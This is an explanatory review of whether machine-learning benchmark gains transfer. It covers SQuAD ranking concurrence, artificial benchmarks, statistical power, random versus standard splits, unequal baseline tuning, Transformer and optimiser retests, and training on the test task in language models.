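A benchmark that always ranked pretrained approaches above the others, but ordered the approaches within each group at random, would still have an average τ of 100/190, or 0.53, with SQuAD. So a good part of the 0.87 may only reflect the widely accepted fact that pretraining helps across benchmarks.

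Looking at the two groups separately is a better test, which is partly why Liu and colleagues plot them in different colours. The rankings of the pretrained approaches still agree well, with 1 to 5 of their 45 pairs reversed on each human-written dataset. Among the older approaches, 5 to 13 of the 45 pairs are reversed.

Overfitting to SQuAD is also most likely in the older group. Liu and colleagues note that researchers often evaluated those approaches only on SQuAD, but usually tested pretrained ones on many benchmarks. A method already tested on many datasets is less likely to perform worse than expected on another. The weaker agreement in the older group therefore deserves more attention than the average over all 20 approaches.

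Much of the disagreement comes from approaches that were almost tied on SQuAD, where five of the ten older approaches score between 72.2 and 73.0. The next table splits all the comparisons on the five human-written datasets by the size of the lead on SQuAD.

| Lead on SQuAD | Comparisons | Order reversed on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 point | 95 | 35 (37%) |
| 1 point or more | 855 | 28 (3%) |

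If the order of these close pairs on SQuAD did not predict their order on other datasets, about half of them would be reversed. A lead of less than one point on SQuAD was therefore only slightly better than guessing at predicting which method would win elsewhere. Some of these reversals must be due to random variation in training, which can also change the order on SQuAD itself.

Larger leads were far more reliable, although 500 of the 855 comparisons were between a pretrained approach and an older one. Even if all 28 reversals were among the other 355 comparisons, their reversal rate would be 8%.

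Two models that nearly tie on SQuAD can also differ widely on other datasets. A version of BERT-Large pretrained by masking whole words led RoBERTa-Large by 0.4 points on SQuAD, but trailed it by four points on CNN and almost five on ReCoRD.

### What the choice of methods leaves out

All 20 approaches come from published papers, and a method was easier to publish if it improved on earlier SQuAD results. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this implicit selection bias. It affects the conclusion in more than one way.

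If researchers select methods for high SQuAD scores, some of the top methods are likely to rank high because of luck or quirks of SQuAD, and these should rank lower when retrained on another dataset. This selection makes overfitting more likely to show up, so it is reassuring that the ranking mostly held.

However, the study covers only a small part of what researchers tried on SQuAD. Most of the approaches in it are well known, and other researchers had already built on several of them. The sample is unlikely to include a change that raised a score by half a point and that nobody used again. The results are therefore better evidence about the methods the field kept than about the average published gain.

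Studies of published SQuAD methods also leave out methods that failed on SQuAD. For example, a researcher might have dropped an idea that lowered the SQuAD score but would have improved results on news articles. Such studies cannot detect this kind of loss, though it may be the most harmful effect of relying on one benchmark.

The choice of hyperparameters is less of a worry, because better tuning would probably raise the agreement between the rankings. Settings tuned for SQuAD may suit an approach badly on another dataset, and five random alternatives are not much of a search. If this hurts some approaches more than others, it will usually make the rankings differ more.

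A more serious limit is that every benchmark in the study is in English and asks for a span of words from a passage. Liu and colleagues converted benchmarks with other formats to this format. They argue that span extraction can test many skills, but say that starting from a different task, such as translation, might have changed their conclusions.

### Smaller training sets and fill-in-the-blank questions

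Liu and colleagues first published the study as a preprint, *Can Small and Synthetic Benchmarks Drive Modeling Innovation?* They asked whether cheaper benchmarks could have led researchers to the same methods, so they also looked for the point at which benchmarks stop agreeing with SQuAD.

Collecting fewer training examples makes a benchmark cheaper, and on SQuAD it hardly changes the ranking of models. When models are trained on only 20,000 of SQuAD's 87,599 examples and tested on the same development questions, RaSoR's score falls from 64.9 to 55.1 and BERT-Large's from 84.2 to 79.3, but only five of the 190 pairs of models are reversed and one is tied.

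With 1,000 training examples, the ranking is much less stable. QANet, one of the stronger older approaches, falls from 72.4 to 7.2, well below RaSoR's 15.5. BERT-Base and the smallest ALBERT score 81.5 and 81.9 on the full dataset, but 31.8 and 57.6 with 1,000 examples. So SQuAD's leaderboard is a poor guide for someone who has only a thousand labelled questions, even if those questions closely resemble SQuAD's.

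Cloze benchmarks also take little work to build, because a program makes the questions by blanking out a word or name in an existing text. The Children's Book Test and LAMBADA, in which systems guess the last word of a passage, both have high concurrence with SQuAD.

The Children's Book Test ranks methods much as SQuAD does, which is a little surprising because Kaushik and Lipton found that a model could fill in half of the test's missing names even when the story was replaced by random words. A benchmark can evidently have serious artefacts and still agree with SQuAD, so high concurrence doesn't prove that either benchmark measures reading.

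DocumentReader's results on CNN, another cloze benchmark, are the study's clearest sign of a method built around SQuAD. The study tests this 2017 method with and without extra linguistic features. The two versions score 69.7 and 69.2 on SQuAD, more than four points above RaSoR, but 72.7 and 72.4 on CNN, about two points below it. Liu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the cause is DocumentReader's preprocessing, which its developers designed for SQuAD and which may also have influenced the network's design.

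Filtering can leave a benchmark unable to compare weaker methods, as it did with ReCoRD. The dataset excludes every question that SAN, a strong pre-BERT model, answered correctly. Most of the older approaches are weaker than SAN, so they can answer few of the remaining questions. All ten older approaches score below 40, while always guessing the most common name would score about 32.5. FusionNet leads RaSoR by eight points on SQuAD but trails it by two on ReCoRD. The pretrained approaches can answer many of the remaining questions, and they rank in nearly the same order as on SQuAD.

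The other benchmark may be too hard or too easy to separate the methods, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the gains on SQuAD were false.

### Artificial benchmarks

The bAbI tasks are too easy for many of the methods. A program generates short stories about a simulated world, with questions that each test one skill, such as counting. Liu and colleagues used 11 of the 20 tasks, with 900 training examples each. On the simplest task, 18 of the 20 approaches scored 100%. The other two, both versions of SpanBERT, which does very well on SQuAD, scored 57% and 61%. On another task, BiDAF++ scored 100% and RoBERTa-Large 39%, although RoBERTa-Large scores more than 17 points higher on SQuAD.

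Liu and colleagues then built two artificial benchmarks of their own. The first, FuzzySyntheticQA, contains no language at all in the usual sense. A program makes each example as follows:

1. Draw 150 random words to form the passage.
2. Pick one of them as the answer.
3. Copy up to ten words from around the answer and leave a blank in its place.
4. Distort the copy by swapping words for similar ones, shuffling nearby words and deleting a fifth of them.

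One such passage contains the words "Pilgrims chop Prosser draftsmanship". The question begins "Pigs corncrake" followed by a blank, and the answer is "chop". A system can find the answer only by looking for the part of the passage that best matches the distorted copy.

For the ten older approaches, this benchmark has a τ of 0.78 with SQuAD, as high as that of any human-written dataset. The agreement disappears when the pretrained approaches are included, because they do so badly on this benchmark. Four of them, including RoBERTa-Large, score below 1%, while FusionNet, one of the older approaches, scores 64.7%.

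FuzzySyntheticQA tests little more than the word-overlap shortcut that Weissenborn and colleagues found in SQuAD. Methods that raised SQuAD scores between 2016 and 2018 were mostly also better at matching scrambled words, and Liu and colleagues point out that this skill alone is enough to reproduce the methods' ranking. This doesn't prove that better matching caused the gains, because a better network may improve at many things together. But if word overlap also helps on NewsQA, HotpotQA and the other datasets, a gain could hold on all of them without any improvement in understanding.

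The second artificial benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, tracks both groups. A program takes 50 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and writes them out with randomly chosen names for each person, place and relation. It then blanks out part of one fact to make the question. It may also turn the relation around, so that "employer" becomes "employee", or replace an item with its category. For example, a passage might include "STS-47 orbits completed 126.0", and the question might be "human spaceflight orbits completed" followed by a blank. To answer, a system has to connect STS-47, a space shuttle mission, with human spaceflight.

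Only 13 of the 190 pairs of methods change order between this benchmark and SQuAD, even though neither its passages nor its questions read like English. Two benchmarks can therefore look completely different and still rank methods similarly. The benchmark's difficulty depends on its varied wording, since every method scored almost 100% when Liu and colleagues removed the alternative names. They suggest that pretrained networks do well on it because they have already learned something about how such words are related.

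### Beyond reading comprehension

In computer vision, *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019) found that improvements on ImageNet correlate closely with improvements on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues compare this result with their own. Results on other language tasks are less favourable.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, used the same measure on tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has learned "jump", "run" and "run twice" should understand "jump twice". They retrained six approaches on four datasets. People wrote the questions in GeoQuery and Spider, and programs generated SCAN and COGS. Researchers had divided these datasets into training and test sets in various ways, such as putting the longest examples in the test set,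 so there were 18 versions to compare.

The average τ between two versions was only 0.22. Chance in training explains some, but not most, of this disagreement. Sun and colleagues also compared runs of the same approaches on the same version with different seeds, and the average τ was 0.76. Of the 15 pairs that six approaches form, about two change order when only the seed changes and about six when the version changes.

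Agreement was better between versions with human-written questions (average τ of 0.54) than between versions with generated data (0.22) or between one of each (0.19). This fits the results from question answering, where human-written datasets agreed with one another and bAbI did not agree with SQuAD. Only 10 of the 153 comparisons reached a τ of 0.7, and seven of those were among GeoQuery and Spider versions, which account for 28 of the 153.

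Testing the same kind of generalisation did surprisingly little to make results agree. The average τ was 0.32 between versions that split different data in the same way, and 0.38 between versions that split the same data in different ways. When test examples were longer than those in training, the average τ across the four datasets was 0.16. Showing that a method handles longer inputs on SCAN therefore gives little reason to expect the same on Spider.

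Familiar vocabulary also affected the ranking. Sun and colleagues replaced some words with invented strings in both the training and test data. The scores of the two pretrained approaches, BART and T5, dropped sharply, while those of the others did not. Although the task's logical structure was the same, the rankings on the altered and original versions correlated with a τ of only 0.23 to 0.69.

Some of the disagreement comes from very low scores. In the SCAN version that tests new uses of "jump", T5 got 95.0% right and none of the other five approaches exceeded 0.4%, so the order among those five is mostly noise. But low scores can't be the main explanation, because Sun and colleagues found no overall relation between how hard two versions were and how well they agreed. A likelier explanation is that these tests are designed to differ from their training data, each in its own way, whereas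 SQuAD and the datasets that agree with it all draw training and test questions from the same source.

### From an artificial benchmark to translation

A ranking doesn't measure how large a gain is on another task. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) tested particular model changes on SCAN and then on machine translation. They added two ideas from another type of network to the Transformer, the design behind BERT and most later language models. One is a learned gate that controls how much each layer uses information from other words. The other is an adjustable preference for words at particular distances.

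Together, the two changes raised accuracy on SCAN's "jump" test from 3.4% to 43.0%. Chaabouni and colleagues then found that a modified version only matched the ordinary Transformer on German–English translation, which has plenty of training data, so the large gain on SCAN did not carry over directly.

The modified version did help with less data. On translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala, it raised BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations, by 3.6% to 13.1%. Another test, modeled on SCAN, used English–French translation. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. In the training data, the noun "response" appeared only with "specific", which follows the noun in French. The test sentences paired it with adjectives such as "new", which come before the noun. The modified version scored 14% better at producing both the right noun and the right adjective.

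So the improvement on SCAN was real, but it was useful for translation only when the task had some of the same difficulties. The SCAN scores would have been almost no help in choosing a method for German–English translation, but they might have helped a good deal with Nepali.

### Retesting dozens of changes to the Transformer

The 20 approaches from SQuAD were mostly successful. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, looked at a sample with many more failures. They wanted to know why few people used the many published improvements to the Transformer, so they reimplemented several dozen of them in one codebase and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters.

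They pretrained each version on web text and then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE (a collection of language-understanding tests), XSum (summarising news articles) and WebQuestions (factual questions with no passage to read). They also trained each version separately on English–German translation. The table shows scores for the standard Transformer and four modified versions. The scales differ between columns, but higher is always better.

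| Version | SuperGLUE | XSum | WebQuestions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 71.7 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| SwiGLU | 76.0 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| Evolved Transformer | 73.7 | 10.8 | 24.1 | 26.6 |
| Transparent attention | 54.3 | 10.4 | 21.2 | 26.8 |
| Universal Transformer | 70.1 | 14.1 | 19.1 | 23.9 |

SwiGLU, a small change to the calculation inside each layer, improved results on every task. Transparent attention did slightly better on translation but much worse on the other three tasks. It was introduced as a way to train deeper translation models, and testing it only on translation would not have revealed the losses elsewhere. The Evolved Transformer did better than the standard Transformer on two tasks but very badly on summarization.

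Most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement. Those that did help usually helped across pretraining, fine-tuning and translation. If the original gains had come mainly from quirks of particular datasets, more changes would probably have behaved like transparent attention, which helped on one task and hurt on others. When a change helps on none of the tasks, that suggests the original gain came from something else in the experiment, such as the code or the training settings.

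Narang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, partly because several of the more elaborate changes that worked came from the same codebase they used. But they changed the code and the tasks together, so they can't say how much each one matters. To check other explanations, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. They also tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer, in case fixed hyperparameters had hurt its performance. Only two improved on its first result, and none matched the standard Transformer.

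Newer changes to the Transformer have done little better. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 of them in 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on the same data with the same settings. They compared average accuracy on 12 language benchmarks and trained the baseline three times to measure how much results varied by chance. Only two changes improved on the baseline by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of changes tested. The larger gain, 0.9 points, came from Softpick, which sets the weakest connections between words to zero.

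In this study, Zhao and colleagues varied the size of the model instead of the dataset and found that gains can also fail in a larger model. At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm, the other successful change, broke down at about the same point with each of three seeds. Seven other promising changes, including Softpick, still beat the baseline at that size, but in a different order. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, and a combination that had been seventh came first. Each of these larger models was trained only once, so the new order is uncertain, but the old one was clearly a weak guide to which change would help most.

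## Small gains, chance and poorly tuned baselines

A new method may score higher than its baselines by chance, or because researchers tuned it more carefully, without being better even on the original benchmark. If the gain then disappears on another dataset, readers can easily mistake this for overfitting to the benchmark.

### How big a SQuAD gain has to be

Suppose we test an old and a new system on SQuAD's 10,570 development questions and mark each answer right or wrong by exact match. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, can't tell us which is better. Let a be the share of questions that only the new system gets right, and b the share that only the old one gets right. The gain is a − b. Its standard error, the typical error due to the choice of questions, is

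SE = √( (a + b − (a − b)²) / n ) ≈ √( (a + b) / n )

where n is the number of questions. If the systems disagree on 8% of the questions, the standard error is √(0.08 / 10,570), or about 0.27 points. By the usual 95% standard, a gain has to be about twice that, so anything under about 0.54 points is indistinguishable from zero. The new system would have to win at least 452 of the 846 questions on which the two disagree.

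Testing both systems on the same questions makes small gains much easier to distinguish from chance. With separate question sets of this size, two systems near 85% accuracy would need to differ by almost one percentage point.

The 8% is realistic for systems in the middle of the leaderboard. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, fitted an equation to how often SQuAD 2.0 submissions agreed. For two closely matched systems, it predicts disagreement on about 8% of questions when accuracy is near 83%, and on about 3% when accuracy is near 91%. With 3% disagreement, the threshold on the development set would be about a third of a point.

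These thresholds apply to two trained systems. A claim about the method behind a system needs a wider margin, because training the same method with another seed gives a different score. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s points, and we average r runs of each method, the standard error becomes

SE = √( 0.27² + 2s² / r )

With s = 0.3 and one run of each method, the threshold rises from 0.54 points to about 1.0. Five runs of each would lower it to about 0.65. Variation between seeds matters even more on recent mathematics tests with only 30 questions, where each answer is worth 3.3 points.

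Testing many ideas makes a lucky result more likely. In Zhao and colleagues' study of Transformer changes, the three baseline runs averaged 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53% on the 12 benchmarks. Given this spread, six of the 19 changes looked significantly better than the baseline. But 19 tests at the 5% level have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁹), and only two of the six changes remained significant after a correction for this.

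Even the result for Softpick, the better of the two, is uncertain, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Comparing three Softpick runs directly with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.005. Multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of tests raises it to 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05.

### Statistical power

A test set can also be too small to detect a real gain. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will find a true difference of a given size to be significant. If the true gain on SQuAD is 0.54 points, random error will push the measured gain below the significance threshold about half the time, so the power is 50%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a true gain of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.77 points on SQuAD.

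Low power also makes statistically significant gains look too large. In an example from Card and colleagues, a new model is truly two points better than the old one, the two disagree on 10% of examples, and the test set has 500 examples. The experiment has a power of about 25%, and the significant gains it finds average nearly four points because small gains don't reach significance. With 2,000 examples, the power is almost 80% and significant gains are overstated by only about 10% on average.

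If researchers publish mainly significant results, we should therefore expect many gains to shrink on a second dataset, even if nobody overfitted anything.

Card and colleagues estimated the smallest gain over the best system of May 2020 that each of several popular test sets could detect with 80% power. The last column shows the average gain in papers that claimed a new record or, for SQuAD 2.0, on its leaderboard.

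| Test set | Examples | Detectable gain, in points | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 |

The averages include large early gains such as BERT's, so later gains were likely to be smaller. A trend line predicted that the next record on SQuAD 2.0 would be a gain of 0.53 points, just below what the test set could reliably detect. Card and colleagues suggest enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them.

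They also looked at 57 claims of improvement on GLUE tasks in 14 papers, most of which reported no significance test. They estimate that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about half of the gains were significant. The results on these test sets aren't enough to tell whether the other gains were real.

The SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard looks more reliable. Card and colleagues compared each of 143 submissions with the best earlier one. Only 19 had improved enough on the development set to give a significance test at least 80% power. Of these, 14 were significantly better on the hidden test set, about as many as expected, as were three other submissions. So few made significant gains mainly because most were clearly worse than the record at the time, so the leaderboard's progress came from a small number of real improvements.

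### Random splits and new text

A significant result on one test set may still depend on how the data was split. In part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, researchers have long divided *Wall Street Journal* text into the same training and test sections. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018, each reported as the best on this split when it came out, and managed to run six of them.

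On the standard split, the six taggers ranked in the published order, and every difference between them was statistically significant. Gorman and Bedrick then retrained the taggers on 20 random splits of the same data, and did the same with OntoNotes, which includes much of the same text, relabeled by a single experienced annotator. The last two columns show the number of splits, out of 20, on which the newer tagger was significantly better after correction for the number of splits.

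| Older and newer tagger | Lead on standard split, in points | Random splits, original labels | Random splits, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.68 | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

Most of the progress held up. The exception was the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS, which was larger on the standard split than two of the leads that held up. Gorman and Bedrick conclude that this lead came from overfitting to the standard split.

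The case is stronger on the new labels, where Stanford did worse than LAPOS on 14 of the 20 splits. On the original labels it did worse on only two, so it may well be slightly better there, though by too little to pass a strict test. The random splits also reuse the same sentences, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 fresh test sets. In a follow-up, Szymański and Gorman (2020) proposed using repeated splits of several datasets to estimate how likely one model is to beat another or be practically equivalent to it.

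Random splits also make the test easier. Shuffling individual sentences puts parts of the same article in both the training and test sets, so more of the words in the test set also appear in the training data. In the standard split, by contrast, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article but only once in the test set.

*We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, a reply by Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), compared random splits with new text that users would expect a system to handle, such as articles from another news source or headlines from a later year. In all seven tasks, models did worse on the new text. When detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, a BERT-based model made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on text from other books. Even deliberately difficult splits were often easier than new text. In five of the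 seven tasks, models trained on short sentences did better on the longest sentences than models did on new text.

Most of these results concern the level of scores, but one example involves a ranking. Søgaard and colleagues removed a tagger's last layer, which chooses the labels for a whole sentence together instead of one at a time. The tagger's score fell from 96.2 to 95.2 on random splits, but rose from 92.7 to 93.0 on articles from another source, the Xinhua news agency. A researcher using random splits would have kept a layer that slightly lowered the score on the Xinhua articles.

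The two papers address different risks, so their advice is compatible. Using random splits helps show whether a gain depends on one division of the data, but not whether it holds on other kinds of text. To test that, Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independent test sets.

### When only the new method is well tuned

Larger test sets and more seeds reduce random error, but they don't correct an unfair comparison. Researchers often spend weeks adjusting a new method but take the baseline's score or settings from an older paper, which favours the new method. This problem is different from tuning on the test set, because it can happen even when everyone uses a separate validation set properly.

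Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested this on models that predict the next word. They compared the LSTM, a standard network from 1997, with two newer designs, the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, which was found by automated search. They held all three to the same size limits and used the same program to tune each one's settings, including the learning rate and several kinds of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Tuning one of the LSTMs took about 1,500 trials.

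The scores below are perplexities. A perplexity of 60 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. All the models have 24 to 28 million parameters.

| Design | Penn Treebank, published earlier | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

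The LSTM went from last place to first. Its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, fell by 10.7, compared with 3.2 for the RHN and 4.3 for NAS. Melis and colleagues think that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, though they can't rule out that their own set-up favours LSTMs. Changing the random seed moved perplexity by about 0.4 on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable, and all the differences in the last two columns are at least that large.

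Settings don't necessarily carry over between datasets either. A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with the settings that were best for Penn Treebank, and 65.9 after tuning on Wikitext-2. Earlier papers had reused Penn Treebank settings in this way. Someone who tuned the RHN on Wikitext-2 but reused the Penn Treebank settings for the LSTM would have found the two roughly level, although the LSTM is about ten points better when both are tuned.

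NAS may be a real case of overfitting to a benchmark. The automated search had picked its design for its score on Penn Treebank. One-layer versions of NAS and the LSTM are practically tied on that dataset, at 59.7 and 59.5, but NAS trails by 3.9 on Wikitext-2. It also did worse than both other designs on Enwik8, a test of predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. Melis and colleagues suspect overfitting but say they would need to test deeper versions of NAS to be sure.

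### Which Transformer changes survived

Narang and colleagues avoided uneven tuning by using the same hyperparameters for nearly all of their Transformer variants. The table shows several changes that helped, with their size and training speed.

| Version | Parameters | Steps per second | SuperGLUE | XSum | WebQuestions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 223M | 3.50 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
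| GeGLU | 223M | 3.55 | 76.0 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| RMS norm | 223M | 3.68 | 75.5 | 17.9 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Mixture of experts | 648M | 3.20 | 74.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100M | 3.18 | 75.4 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232M | 2.24 | 76.8 | 17.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |

GeGLU and RMS norm are small changes that don't slow the model down. GeGLU is closely related to SwiGLU, and RMS norm is a simpler way to keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer have many more parameters but use only some of them for each word. Mixture of softmaxes, which changes how the model calculates word probabilities, is more than a third slower and does slightly worse on two of the tasks. Making the network deeper and narrower also tended to help, but made it somewhat slower.

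Chance can't explain the best of these gains. Narang and colleagues ran the first part of pretraining five times for each version. SwiGLU lowered the average loss (the model's prediction error) from 2.182 to 2.127, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.005 or less. The SuperGLUE scores are less reliable. GeLU, another small change, scored four points higher than the standard Transformer even though their final pretraining losses were the same, so some of the four-point gains on that benchmark may be partly noise.

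The small changes also lasted. By 2026, Zhao and colleagues were treating SwiGLU and RMS norm as part of the standard design, used in model families such as Llama and Qwen. In their test, GeGLU and SwiGLU performed almost equally well.

Fixed settings may suit the old design better than the new one. Narang and colleagues answer that a really useful change shouldn't depend on careful tuning, and that the shared settings should have happened to suit at least a few of the changes that failed. This standard is sensible for someone who wants an improvement that works without much effort, but less fair to a method that needs different settings to work at all.

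### Faster training, or a slow baseline?

Optimisers, the rules that update a model's parameters during training, are an example of such methods. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models, but many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, because even similar optimisers can need very different settings. For example, the best weight decay (a pull of the parameters towards zero) was about 0.6 for Lion but 0.1 for AdamW.

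They changed one setting at a time, keeping any value that clearly lowered the validation loss, until no change helped. They did this for models of 130 to 520 million parameters, then used the trends to choose settings for models of 1.2 billion. To measure the speedup, they calculated how much training text AdamW would need to reach the same loss as the new optimiser. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens and the new optimiser needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

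Much of the claimed progress came from weak baselines. Several earlier papers had used AdamW with a learning rate taken from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Raising the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the new optimisers. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Soap's inventors had tuned their baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

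Some of the gain was real, since Muon, Soap and Kron were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters. These optimizers treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and Soap were only about 1.1 times as fast. Muon also had a lower loss than AdamW at that size, but it did not score higher on average across ten language benchmarks (67.0% against 67.2%).

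The ranking of the new optimisers also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was best with smaller amounts, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times the usual recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. Rankings made partway through training could be wrong, because the loss curves sometimes crossed near the end.

New optimisers may still be useful for large models. Wen and colleagues tested no model above 1.2 billion parameters, and the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a version of Muon. Another careful comparison from 2025, by Semenov and colleagues, found that two other optimisers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because that study processed much less text per training step. Even well-tuned comparisons can therefore disagree when training conditions differ.

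### Reporting the tuning budget

Few researchers can run 1,500 trials for every baseline. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a remedy that takes less compute, which is to report how well a method is likely to perform after any given amount of tuning. Researchers already train many versions of a model while searching for good settings, but usually report only the best one. They can use the scores from all the versions to estimate how performance changes with more tuning.

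Suppose a researcher has tried N random combinations of settings and recorded the validation score of each. Let F(v) be the share of those scores that are at most v, and F⁻(v) the share strictly below v. The best of n random trials is at most v only if all n are, which has an estimated probability of F(v)ⁿ. The expected best score after n trials is then

E(n) = Σ v × [ F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ ]

where the sum runs over the different scores observed. If three trials scored 70, 80 and 90, the expected best score is 80 after one trial. After two, it is 70 × 1/9 + 80 × 3/9 + 90 × 5/9, or 84.4.

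Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one. In the example, the estimate is too low because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. For three trials it gives 86.7, although the best of the three scored 90. For two trials it gives 84.4, while averaging the best score over every pair of different trials would give 86.7. The difference matters most near the end of the curve, when n is close to N.

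Dodge and colleagues used the curve to compare logistic regression with a neural network on a sentiment task, running 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score until about ten trials, after which the neural network did better. A paper that gave the network 50 trials and logistic regression five could therefore report a gain that is partly due to the extra tuning. With five trials each, logistic regression would probably score higher.

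Dodge and colleagues also found that whether and how to use ELMo, an older word-representation method, depended on the computing budget. An earlier paper had concluded that leaving ELMo's parameters fixed is better than training them further on the new task. Dodge and colleagues reached the same conclusion with between six hours and a day of computing. With ten days, further training was better, and with less than two hours it was best not to use ELMo at all.

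The curve shows unequal tuning effort, but researchers still choose which settings to search, and a narrow or badly placed range can keep a baseline's score low however many trials they run. The formula behind the curve also assumes that they picked the settings at random. If they adjusted them by hand after each result, as many do, the formula no longer describes how much work the final score took.

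## Why benchmarks rank language models differently

Teams on the SQuAD leaderboard could all train their models on the same 87,599 questions. Companies now train language models on their own mixtures of data, which they often keep secret. Testers usually evaluate the finished model on a benchmark without further training, a practice researchers call direct evaluation. The model's score depends partly on how closely its training happened to resemble that benchmark, so it can lead on one benchmark and trail on another even if nobody has overfitted to either test set.

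### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any training that draws on knowledge of a benchmark's task. Unlike contamination, it doesn't involve the test questions. Researchers agree that contamination is a fault, but training on the test task is harder to object to because developers want their models to answer questions well.

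Training can prepare a model for a benchmark's type of question in several ways. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 mixed examples of instructions and answers into the pretraining text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. Newly written questions in an old benchmark's style, such as GSM1k, can expose contamination, but they don't remove this kind of advantage because the model has practised the same type of question.

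To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models (models with no later training to follow instructions) and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. They tested them on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Newer models might do better simply because they had more computing power, so the researchers estimated each model's training compute C and fitted the equation

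A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point where models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Both leads fell to 0.5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, because the older models gained much more from the extra training. Some of them went from guessing to scoring far above chance.

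They also produced the gap on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned both groups further, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. In a cloze test, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks one. The table shows the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in points. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

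| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

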